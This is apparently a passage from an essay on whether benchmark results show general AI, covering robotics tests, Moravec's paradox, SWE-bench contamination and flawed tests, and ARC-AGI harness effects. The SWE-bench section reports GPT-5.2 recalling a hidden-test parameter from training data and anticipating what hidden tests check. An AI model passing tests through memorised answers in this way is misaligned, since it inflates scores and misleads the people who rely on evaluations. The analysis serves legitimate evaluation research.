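LIBERO is a simulated test in which a robot arm does short tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. In 2025 Moo Jin Kim, Chelsea Finn and Percy Liang reported an average success rate of 97.1% on its four main sets of tasks, after training on demonstrations of the same tasks. Later that year Senyu Fei and colleagues made modest changes to the camera angle, the robot's starting position and other conditions, and success rates fell from about 95% to below 30% in the worst cases. As with ImageNet, the nearly perfect scores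 had depended on the particular test. Rewording the instructions made little difference, but only because the models largely ignored them.

The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge tested a simulated robot with two arms and wheels on 50 longer household chores, many of which involved moving between rooms and handling several objects. The winning entry scored 26%, with partial credit for unfinished tasks. Developers had 10,000 training demonstrations, recorded by people controlling the robot remotely. These demonstrations show that the simulated body could do the chores, so the low score was mainly due to the software controlling it.

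Results on real robots were mixed. In April 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data. In December, it tested robots on deliberately awkward chores, such as turning a sock the right way out and washing a greasy pan. They succeeded about half the time, after separate training for each chore. The company ran this test itself, and a person would hardly ever fail at most of these tasks.

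Robot software is improving quickly, so the best systems in late 2026 probably do better than these results. But models from 2026 still make mistakes even when they only have to answer questions about what a robot would see. On ERQA, a test of this kind, the four models in *ResVision* scored 64% to 69% without the paper's resizing and zoom tools, and at most 75% with them.

### Moravec's paradox

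In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution had refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so we hardly notice using them. Abstract reasoning is recent and poorly optimised, so it feels difficult even when the problem is fairly simple. Moravec therefore expected the skills that people find effortless to be the hardest to build in machines.

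The results for household robots and for tracing lines fit Moravec's paradox well. Object recognition fits less well, because it is a very old skill in evolutionary terms, yet machines reached human level on ImageNet long before they could hold a conversation. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that the paradox describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on, and does not predict which ones will be hard.

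A difference in training data explains much of the same pattern. Developers of language and image models could start with the trillions of words and billions of photographs that people have put on the web. Almost nobody records the forces their fingers apply during household tasks, such as turning a sock the right way out. Robotics companies have to collect such data themselves, often by having people operate robots by hand, and they count it in thousands of hours. If data is the main obstacle, the lag could shrink quickly once enough robots are at work, whereas Moravec's explanation gives less reason to expect this.

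Chores are also hard because mistakes accumulate. A robot that completes each of 20 steps with 95% reliability, and cannot recover from a mistake, finishes the whole chore only 36% of the time. A language model can often correct a bad sentence in the next one, but a robot that drops a glass may have to clean up the broken pieces. Driving takes many more decisions than washing a pan, but a car has only a few controls and mainly has to avoid touching things, while a household robot has to touch nearly everything it works on.

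The development claim is untested for housework, because no robot yet does it at human level. The lag in household robotics matters more for the development claim about language. Machines could hold a convincing conversation by 2025, but at the end of that year the best robots still failed about half the time on chores most adults can do. If general intelligence includes the ability to guide a body through housework, it had not arrived with language. A delay of a year or two is weak evidence against Bostrom's "very short step", but the evidence will grow stronger with each further year without capable household robots.

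Some failures count against a claim of general intelligence even if, as a defender could reply, general intelligence concerns cognitive tasks and washing up is not one. A clumsy robot hand would not count, but failing to work out what to do with a hand that people can operate successfully by remote control would. So would losing track of a rope in a picture.

Physical Intelligence builds its robot systems on vision-language models, so methods from language and vision do carry over to robots, as Chow's version of the development claim requires. But the further work consists of training on robot data. When the company trained an ordinary vision-language model on the awkward chores, without the large body of robot data its own system had first learned from, the model completed none of them.

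## Programming

Machines have much more data on programming than on housework, because developers have put enormous amounts of code on the web. Attempts are also faster, because a computer can check much of the work by running the program, whereas every attempt at housework takes time in the physical world. Yampolskiy nevertheless classed programming as AI-hard, meaning at least as hard as any AI-complete problem. Between 2023 and 2026, the best published score on its best-known benchmark, SWE-bench, rose from 2% to 94%, although the higher score is on an easier version of the test. SWE-bench is also the best-documented case of contamination among the tasks that people have called AI-complete.

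### Programs that answer questions

Yampolskiy defines programming as turning a description in ordinary language into source code that meets every requirement, stated or implied. One of his examples is a student assignment to write a program that plays noughts and crosses. Students know that the computer should take less than a minute over each move, even though the assignment doesn't include this requirement.

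His argument that programming is AI-hard is a reduction from the Turing test:

1. Take any remark the interrogator might make, such as "Did you sleep well?"
2. Turn it into an assignment to write a program whose reply to this remark nobody could tell from an average person's reply. If the remark depends on what came before, attach the conversation so far.
3. Run the program and send its output to the interrogator.
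4. Do the same with the next remark.

A perfect programmer could therefore pass the Turing test, so programming is AI-hard if the Turing test is AI-complete. Yampolskiy doesn't call programming AI-complete because his definition covers only problems that people can solve, and some programming assignments may be beyond them. His example was writing a program that passes the Turing test. People have arguably done that since, but nobody can write a program that correctly decides whether any given program will ever stop, because Turing proved in 1936 that no such program exists.

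The argument relies on the proof that the Turing test is AI-complete, which has serious gaps. The assignment in step 2 also has a one-line solution, such as a program that prints "Not really, the neighbours had a party," so all the difficulty is in choosing the sentence to print. One could similarly hold a printed question up to a camera and call answering it a vision task. Even if the proof were sound, the argument would show only that some possible programming assignments require whatever conversation requires, not that fixing the date format in an accounting package does.

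Implied requirements are a better reason to think that ordinary programming needs broad intelligence. A theatre that orders a booking system may not mention that two people must never get the same seat, or that a customer might close the browser halfway through paying. Programmers fill such gaps from general knowledge. SWE-bench offers some evidence of how much ordinary work depends on this knowledge, because its items are real requests that people wrote for other people.

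### From bug report to hidden tests

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, built the benchmark from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and discuss it. When users find a fault or want a new feature, they post a description called an issue. Someone then proposes a change to the code, called a pull request, which often comes with automated tests. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular projects written in the Python language, and turned 2,294 of them into test items:

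1. They chose pull requests that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue, and that added or changed tests.
2. They restored the code to its state before the change and ran the new tests. At least one had to fail.
3. They applied the human programmer's change and ran the tests again. At least one failing test had to pass now.
4. The model under test gets the text of the issue and the old code, but not the tests or the human solution.
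5. The examiners apply the model's change and run the tests. The model succeeds only if the tests that the human change repaired now pass and the tests that worked before still do.

One item comes from SymPy, a program for algebra. A user reported that the function `kernS` crashed when given the text "(2*x)/(x-1)", with an error about an unassigned variable. The hidden test calls the function with the same text and checks that it returns the right expression. The model can fix the fault in any way, as long as the function then works and nothing else breaks.

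The issue texts average 195 words, while the projects average 438,000 lines of code. The human solutions change an average of about 33 lines. Much of the work is therefore finding the right place to edit, which depends on understanding both the issue and the code.

Nobody has measured a human baseline on these items. The original programmers' solutions all pass, but only because the tests came with those solutions. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) estimates how long the repairs would take an engineer who can work out the solution, and predicts that typical engineers would solve fewer than 100%. A score of 90% may be above or below what a competent programmer new to the project would get.

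### Two sets and their scores

SWE-bench scores come from two main sets of items, the original set and SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI suspected that many of the original items were unfair, so it had 93 developers review 1,699 of them. Three developers judged each item, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious fault. This removed 68% of the reviewed items, mostly because the tests might reject correct solutions or the issue was too vague. OpenAI and the benchmark's makers then selected 500 of the remaining items to form the Verified set, which they released in August 2024.

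| Date | System | Set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2 | Original | 1.96% |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | Original | 16% |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | Verified | 33.2% |
| About August 2025 | Best system | Verified | 74.9% |
| February 2026 | Best system | Verified | 80.9% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Verified | 93.9% |

GPT-4o's score doubled in August 2024 when OpenAI tested the same model on SWE-bench Verified, a reviewed subset of SWE-bench. The subset has a larger share of quick repairs, but OpenAI also found higher scores among items of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the review had mainly removed impossible items.

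Some of the later progress came from better harnesses, the software around a model during a test. In the 2023 experiment, a search program selected some files and Claude 2 had to write its change using those. When Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 the files that needed editing, its score rose from 2% to 4.8%. Newer harnesses let a model search the project, run code and try again. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set, GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the harness.

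The last score in the table comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. It is an average over five trials, according to *SWE-bench*, an online summary of that document. Ofir Press, who co-created the benchmark, accepted that the score showed saturation in the Hacker News discussion *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*.

A high score on SWE-bench Verified is mainly evidence that a model can do short repairs. OpenAI's reviewers estimated that 196 of the 500 repairs would take an engineer less than 15 minutes, and only 45 would take more than an hour.

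### Tests that reject correct work

By early 2026 the best scores on SWE-bench Verified were rising slowly, and OpenAI wanted to know whether this was due to limits of the models or faults in the problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%), even though all of them had passed the review in 2024.

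In 49 problems, the tests required details that the issue didn't mention. For example, one issue is a request for pylint, a tool for checking Python code, to show certain type information in its diagrams. The hidden tests try to import a function named `get_annotation`, because the human programmer happened to write one with that name. A solution that produces correct diagrams will still fail if its function has a different name.

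In 26 other problems, the tests checked work that the problem description didn't mention. For example, one SymPy pull request repaired three separate faults, but the problem description covers only one. Models often fixed that fault correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven problems had miscellaneous defects.

These are not implied requirements in Yampolskiy's sense. A programmer can infer from general knowledge that a game shouldn't take an hour to make a move, but not that a function must be called `get_annotation`.

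The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI chose because o3 had trouble with them. The 82 faulty problems are about 16% of the whole set. If nobody could solve them from the description alone, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, only slightly above the best score at the time.

The same report gives evidence that some of the answers were in models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the issue does not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentions that this parameter may have appeared around version 4.1 or 4.2, and that hidden tests will check the new behaviour. The code it was working on predated the parameter, so the information must have come from its training data.

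OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three other models about every problem, changing its approach over 15 turns. All three produced details they should not have had. Gemini 3 Flash produced one problem's description and exact correction from its ID number alone. OpenAI published these as examples and did not report how many of the 500 problems each model could recall, so they show that contamination exists but not how much it raises scores.

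### Above the apparent ceiling

Flawed tests lower the score of a system that works only from the description. Contamination raises scores, especially on the flawed items, because remembering the original solution supplies the arbitrary details. If one of two equally good programmers has seen the original solutions, both might solve the 418 problems that have no known faults, while only that one also solves the other 82. This difference at the top of the scale would be due entirely to memory.

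Claude Mythos Preview's score of 93.9% is therefore suspicious. It means the model solved about 470 of the 500 problems. Even if it solved all 418 problems without known faults, it must also have solved about 52 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers called extremely difficult or impossible.

Memory is the obvious explanation, but there are others. A model may guess a function's name from the naming habits of the surrounding code. It may also fix related faults without being asked, and so pass tests that cover the extra work. The engineers may also have been too quick to call a problem impossible. *Section 6*, a companion summary of Anthropic's document, reports that the model's gains on SWE-bench persisted after Anthropic filtered for memorised solutions, at every threshold it tried. This is some evidence that memory is not the whole explanation. However, Anthropic was checking its own model,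 and the filter can remove only the memorised solutions it detects.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks from public and private projects. OpenAI's contamination probe had found fewer and milder cases in Pro than in Verified, and no model reproduced a complete solution word for word. But the best score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and in July 2026 OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher reviewed them and found 200 broken, while panels of five engineers reviewed the same tasks and found 249 broken.

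Some of these faults make a task easier. If the tests check too little of the requested feature, an incomplete solution can pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. The faults in the other 180 or so broken tasks should mostly make success harder. The best model scored 80.3%, or 587 tasks, so it must have passed at least 36 of those 180, even if it passed everything else. This excess is smaller than on Verified, and there is little sign of memorised solutions, so good guesses are a more plausible explanation here.

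Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. Keeping future tests private would protect their answers, but Akhtar and colleagues found no clear sign that private benchmarks saturate more slowly than public ones.

### Searching for copies and asking for recall

The most direct way to look for contamination is to search a model's training text for the test items. Emami and colleagues did this for Winograd schemas and found a modest effect. The method is less useful for SWE-bench. Outsiders cannot search the training data of the leading commercial models, and a search would probably find the projects anyway, since such data usually includes public GitHub code. Finding a copy doesn't show that the model learned the solution from it or needed it. A search can also miss paraphrases, such as a blog post that explains the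 fix in other words.

Another method is to ask the model for something it could know only from memory. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) gave ten models the name of a project and the text of an issue, but none of the code, and asked which file needed changing. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the SWE-bench Verified problems. On issues from seven popular projects outside SWE-bench, the highest score was 53% in the paper's summary and 56% in its chart.

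This comparison mixes several causes. Some issues mention the file, but o3 still scored 70% on the Verified problems that don't. The reviewers in 2024 also removed vaguely written issues, so the files may be easier to identify from the remaining descriptions. And a model that knows how Django is organised can often work out where a login fault must be without having seen the test item, as an experienced Django developer could.

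A comparison within the SWE-bench projects removes some of these doubts. o3 scored 69% on other items from the original benchmark, which nobody had selected for clarity, and 59% on newer issues from the same projects. The other nine models also did worse on the newer issues. Familiarity with the projects would not by itself explain such a consistent drop, unless the projects had changed a lot in the meantime.

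Liang and colleagues also deleted the functions that needed correcting and asked models to write them again. They measured how much of the result matched the human version in runs of five consecutive tokens, the small units of text that models process. For Claude 4 Opus, the overlap was 35% on Verified, 29% on other original items and 18% on newer issues. In another experiment, they showed models the code just before each correction and asked them to continue. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one corrected passage exactly in 32% of the Verified problems. This experiment had no comparison with new problems, and a one-line correction can be easy to guess, so some of these matches may be luck.

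Asking a model to recall solutions can miss contamination, because the model may have learned from a solution without being able to recite it. It can also make contamination look more important than it is, since a model that recites a solution might have been able to solve the problem anyway.

### New problems

Testers can also compare a model's results on problems from before and after its training data ends. In the original SWE-bench experiment, Claude 2 was given the files that needed editing and solved 4.9% of the problems from before 2023 and 4.2% of the later ones. Jimenez and colleagues found this promising, but both scores were so close to zero that contamination could hardly have made a visible difference.

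Benchmarks such as SWE-rebench, which uses GitHub issues, and LiveCodeBench, which uses programming contests, keep adding new problems to make the comparison possible for recent models. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 SWE-rebench problems created after the model's release. It solved 19 of them, or 17%, compared with 47% on SWE-bench Verified.

That 30-point gap could reflect extensive contamination, but the newer problems could also be harder or have worse tests. Human reviewers selected the Verified problems for clear descriptions and fair tests, and most are quick to fix. Having people attempt both sets would help to settle the question.

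New problems also stay new only until the next models are trained. Even before then, an issue written last week may concern a project whose code appeared thousands of times in the model's training data, which gives the model an advantage.

### Renaming the code

In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues change how the problems look without changing the problems themselves. Their software rewords the issue, renames the project's files and functions, reorders the functions within files, and rewrites some of the code near the fault without changing what it does. For example, Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite` in everything the model is shown. The program behaves as before, and the same hidden tests check the model's solution.

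| Model | Original | Renamed only | All changes | Average actions, original → all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% | 20 → 33 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% | 11 → 20 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% | 46 → 100 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | – | 42.3% | 51 → 92 |

Every model lost between 6 and 14 points. Gemini lost the most, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 problems with the strongest signs of leakage. Renaming caused most of the loss, and rewording the issue alone made almost no difference. The two models they analysed used over 80% of their extra actions to explore the project. In one Django problem, an agent needed 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones, but submitted the same correction both times.

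The drop could also come from the new names being worse. Programmers choose names that explain the code. A reader would expect "Query" to fetch data and "Ledger" to involve accounting, so the new names could mislead a person as well. Chen and colleagues checked this by applying their changes to the 110 new SWE-rebench problems. GPT-5.4-mini solved 17% with and without the changes, which they take as evidence that the changes don't make problems harder.

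That check is weak because it rests on so few successes. On Verified, the model lost about a quarter of its successes. The same proportional loss from 19 successes on the new problems would be about five, which chance alone could hide. The agent also needed more steps on the new problems after the renaming. A better check would have programmers who don't know the project work on both versions.

Rewriting can also miss contamination, because a model might still reproduce a memorised fix after the names change. The measured loss may therefore understate the effect of memorisation, or overstate it because the new names were worse. Even so, all four models kept roughly three quarters or more of their original successes. If their scores came mainly from familiarity with the code, such thorough changes should have lowered them further. The models in this study were fairly small or cheap, however,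 and leading models may have memorised more. Claude 4 Opus, the largest Claude model that Liang and colleagues tested, also reproduced the most code.

Contamination therefore explains the highest SWE-bench scores much better than the earlier rise. A model could move from 84% to 94% by remembering solutions to a few dozen flawed problems. To get from 2% to 70% the same way, it would have to remember hundreds of solutions well enough to apply them in a large project, which is hard to reconcile with the modest drop in scores after renaming.

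### Work outside the benchmark

Passing the tests is a lower standard than having a project's maintainers accept the change. Maintainers also care whether other people can read the code, whether it fits the project's design, and whether it will cause problems later. Hidden tests measure little of this. OpenAI points out that programmers wrote these issues and changes to work with each other, often with long discussions between contributors and maintainers. SWE-bench removes the discussion. That is unfair to models when the tests depend on something people agreed there, but it also means models don't have to ask questions or respond to criticism.

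Reports from companies suggest that models can do much larger jobs than those in SWE-bench. According to The Decoder, the payment company Stripe claims that Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model released in 2026, completed a migration (a systematic change to existing code) in a codebase of 50 million lines in one day. Stripe says the work would have taken a whole team more than two months. Private code is unlikely to be in a model's training data, so memorised solutions don't explain the result.

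A migration is a favourable case, though, because people have already decided what the new code should do, the old code serves as a detailed specification, and the same kind of change recurs thousands of times. Stripe's comparison also relies on an estimate of how long a team would have taken, and the report doesn't cover how much checking its engineers did afterwards. The claim is good evidence that models can do useful work in unfamiliar code under supervision, but weak evidence that they could replace the team.

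Scores on other benchmarks also vary widely, so the models' programming ability, though real, is less general than 94% on SWE-bench Verified suggests. Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro but 29.3% on FrontierCode, which was the highest score on that coding benchmark. Claude Mythos Preview scored 59% on a version of SWE-bench whose issues include screenshots and design sketches, 35 points below its score on Verified.

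The evidence here counts against the system claim, at least for short repairs with fair tests. Claude Fable 5 is far from generally intelligent, since it failed nearly all the visual puzzles in Zhang and colleagues' study. Defenders of the claim can reply that without a human baseline nobody has shown that the model repairs software as well as people do, and that programming includes deciding what to build.

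It is less clear whether a narrow system could have done the same. Jimenez and colleagues trained one, SWE-Llama, on 19,000 repairs from other projects. Given the right files, it solved 91 problems and Claude 2 solved 110, so specialisation was competitive at first. The systems that later led the benchmark were general-purpose models. As with translation, they may have led because their developers had far more computing power, not because software repair requires breadth.

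Unlike the other tasks, programming offers a mechanism for the development claim, because AI systems are software. A machine that programs as well as people could do part of the work of building its successor, which might make the "short step" shorter. The 94% score is only about six months old, which is too recent to test this. SWE-bench also covers only part of the work of building an AI system. Each item starts with a problem that somebody has already noticed and described, whereas an AI researcher often has to do both before programming anything.

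## ARC-AGI and visual analogy puzzles

SWE-bench shows how much a model's memory of published solutions can inflate its score. In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, released ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles designed so that memorized solutions would not help. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the puzzles used for official scores are secret. The puzzles resemble Bongard problems, an older kind of visual puzzle that some writers have called AI-complete.

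### Two kinds of puzzle

The Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard published 100 visual puzzles in the 1960s. Each shows six pictures on the left and six on the right, and the solver has to say what distinguishes the two groups. In one of the easiest, every picture on the left contains a large shape and every picture on the right a small one. The solver has to ignore whether the shapes are triangles or circles, and whether they are filled or hollow.

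Bongard problems are arguably AI-complete because the difference between the two sets of pictures could be almost anything a person can see, so programmers can't list the possibilities in advance. Beger, Yi and colleagues note in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) that vision-language models have done poorly on these problems, apparently because they have more trouble seeing the pictures than reasoning about them.

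In each task of Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the solver usually sees about three pairs of input and output grids and then has to produce the exact output for a new input. In one task, the grids are three by three, and each row of the input has one grey cell. In the output, the whole row is red if the grey cell was on the left, yellow if it was in the middle and green if it was on the right. A computer can mark the answer, whereas the answer to a Bongard problem is a sentence that a person has to judge.

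Chollet meant ARC tasks to require only what psychologists call core knowledge, the basic ideas about objects, small numbers, shapes and goals that children have from an early age. The tasks don't involve language or facts about the world.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that skill at a fixed task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise a system's skill as much as they like by adding training data or built-in knowledge. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used general intelligence to learn it, but a chess program need not have. He concluded that "there is no task X such that skill at X demonstrates intelligence", unless X is itself a test of acquiring new skills across a broad range of tasks. If he is right, the system claim is false for reading, translation, driving and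 every other ordinary task.

François Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system "turns experience and priors into skill at previously unknown tasks". Priors are what the system knows at the start. Suppose two programs with similar starting knowledge reach the same level at a new card game, one after 20 games and the other after 20 million. By this definition, the first is far more intelligent.

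The definition of intelligence as efficient learning has critics. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people ordinarily mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that tying the definition to one class of abstract puzzle could mean measuring aptitude for those puzzles instead of intelligence.

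Chollet wrote that a human-level ARC solver would represent "the ability to program an AI from demonstrations ..." for a wide range of tasks that normally need human-like intelligence. He expected the solver's scope to be "close to that of human cognition". As evidence, he pointed out that people's scores on similar intelligence tests predict their success at other cognitive tasks. But he had rejected this kind of inference for chess, since a correlation found among people need not hold for machines.

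Chollet called the claim "highly speculative" and said that it might "well prove fully incorrect". He compared it to the hopes of Allen Newell, a founder of AI, that progress in chess would lead to progress on broad cognitive abilities. He acknowledged that nobody had established whether ARC scores predict anything outside the test. He designed ARC to measure "broad" generalization, across a category of related tasks, rather than the "extreme" generalization that he equated with general intelligence.

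### Three versions

ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the benchmark, renamed the original set ARC-AGI-1 and has released two successors. The scores in the table come from ARC Prize's contests, tests and results page.

| Version | Human results | Best or notable machine scores |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 64% on average on public tasks; 97% and 98% for two testers on private tasks | 54% (2024 contest); 88% (o3 preview, December 2024); about 98% (2026) |
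| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | At least two testers solved each task | 3.0% (o3, May 2025); 24% (2025 contest); 92.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | People can solve every game; OpenAI estimates an average score of 48% | 0.50% (at release); 30.2% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026); 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The Akhtar study still counted ARC-AGI as unsaturated.

The human results vary widely because they measure different things. ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 because at least two people solved each task, out of the two to ten members of the public who tried it. That shows the tasks are fair, but an average person would score less than 100%. A model that scored 70% on ARC-AGI-1 would beat the average person but fall far short of the two testers.

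ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games with no instructions, so players have to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by acting. Its measure of success is action efficiency, which *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines as the number of moves a player needs to solve a new game on first contact. For each level, ARC Prize took the median number of actions, *h*, among the human testers who finished it. If a system takes *a* actions, where *a* is more than *h*, its score for the level is

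(*h* / *a*)²

so a system that uses twice as many actions as the median gets only 25%, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out. A player who finished every level but needed 44% more actions than the median would score about 48%. OpenAI's low estimate for the average tester is therefore compatible with people being able to solve every game.

### How the scores rose

The early gains came mostly from systems built for ARC. The best entry in the 2024 contest reached 54% by training a language model on many altered copies of the puzzles, then training it again on each new puzzle's demonstrations, a step called test-time training. NVARC, the 2025 winner, used the same approach with large numbers of artificial training puzzles and scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 per task (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). In 2019, Chollet wanted tasks for which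 developers could not easily generate new practice material, and NVARC's success suggests that he didn't fully achieve this.

Chollet expected solvers to search over programs. Such a solver generates many short programs, runs each on the demonstrations, keeps those that reproduce the outputs, and applies the best ones to the new grid. Some later systems use a language model to write the programs and improve them over several rounds.

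Other systems are much smaller than large language models, which have many billions of parameters, or adjustable numbers. The Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC has 76,000 parameters and no training before it sees the puzzle. It spends about 20 minutes on each puzzle, looking for a compact description of the grids, and solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. It learns from very little experience, but what it learns is only about coloured grids.

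General-purpose models made most of the later progress by reasoning at length before answering. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. Developers also added refinement loops, in which software has the model propose a solution, checks it, and returns the errors for another attempt. A loop from the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% and its cost per task from $0.81 to $31. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in efficiency more than a thousandfold.

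Refinement works well here because a solver can check any proposed rule against the demonstrations. Chollet and colleagues think that AI can now reliably automate tasks that allow such checks and are well covered by the model's training data. Refinement may therefore help much less with tasks such as advising a friend, where nobody can test the answer right away.

NVARC, the Tiny Recursive Model and CompressARC are narrow systems. Poetiq's system is partly narrow, because it combines a general-purpose model with a loop specific to ARC. No purely narrow system in these results came close to the best general-purpose models, so narrow systems have been less successful on ARC than on most of the earlier tasks. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because contest entries run under strict limits on computing power. The 2024 winner also scored only ten points below the average person, on somewhat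 harder tasks.

General-purpose models are a bigger problem for the system claim. The preview of o3 beat the average person on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, but few people would say it matched humans on most cognitive tasks. Five months later, the released version of o3 scored 3.0% on harder puzzles in the same format. GPT-5.6 Sol then mastered that format but scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the official test. The reduction claim is even less plausible, because ARC tasks exclude language and world knowledge, and most problems people solve involve one or the other.

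### One model, two scores

Part of GPT-5.6 Sol's trouble with ARC-AGI-3 came from the official test harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older moves instead of deleting them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, still below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester.

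GPT-6 Astra's results show the same effect on a larger scale. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses on unpublished games. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra kept only the notes it wrote. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also kept its reasoning between turns and condensed long records. The table gives each run's score and total cost to the nearest hundred dollars, by how much reasoning the testers allowed.

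| Reasoning effort | Standard, score | Provider Adapter, score | Standard, cost | Provider Adapter, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

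With the Provider Adapter and no extra reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. The higher-scoring runs also cost less, but the best one still cost $18,800. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the same money would have paid for nearly 1,500 human attempts.

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores came from different harnesses, and admits that TNW's own coverage made the same comparison. The like-for-like figures are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement in two months.

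The 62.7% score is better for comparing models from different companies because every model gets the same minimal software. For the claim about whole systems, 99.9% is more relevant, provided that the harness doesn't contain help with these particular games. Letting a model remember its own reasoning doesn't count as such help, because human testers remembered theirs and OpenAI uses the same settings in its ordinary products.

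A harness with a maze solver written by its developers would be different, because part of the skill would then be theirs. The case is less clear when the model writes the maze solver itself, as Astra did in a third setup that allowed it to run code. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers had no such tools.

Harnesses also make it easy to publish impressive scores that are hard to compare. The software project Strands Agents reports a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 in its own harness, against 30.16% in the official test. If this self-reported figure is accurate, the change of harness raised Opus 5's score by more than switching from Opus 5 to Astra would have under standard conditions.

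With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, so by ARC Prize's measure it learned these games more efficiently than people. This doesn't establish that it was more efficient by Chollet's definition, which also accounts for prior experience. The action count starts with the first move and leaves out everything Astra learned in training. A person who had played thousands of similar puzzle games would also need fewer moves than a newcomer.

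### The intended rule or a surface pattern

A correct grid doesn't show how a model found it. Beger and colleagues investigated this with ConceptARC, a simpler set of 480 puzzles about ideas such as "inside and outside". They asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to state the rule as well as produce the grid, then judged by hand whether each rule captured the idea the puzzle's designers intended.

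In one puzzle the intended rule is to output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the colours that appear least often, sort them by their code numbers, and take the second smallest. This rule fits the demonstrations and happens to give the right answer, but the code numbers are an arbitrary way of writing colours as text.

When the models saw the grids as text and could run code, o3 produced the correct grid for 75.6% of the puzzles, compared with 73% for people, who saw pictures. o3 gave an unintended or wrong rule for about 27% of its correct grids. That share was also about 27% for Gemini, 19% for Claude, and about 7% for people.

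The difference between people and models is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids. If all of these were also unintended, the human figure would be about 26%, nearly the same as o3's. People might also have noticed patterns in the code numbers if they had seen numbers instead of pictures, but nobody has tested this.

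Accuracy can also understate how often a model identifies the intended rule. Given the puzzles as images, o3 produced the right grid for 29% of them but described the intended rule for 40%.

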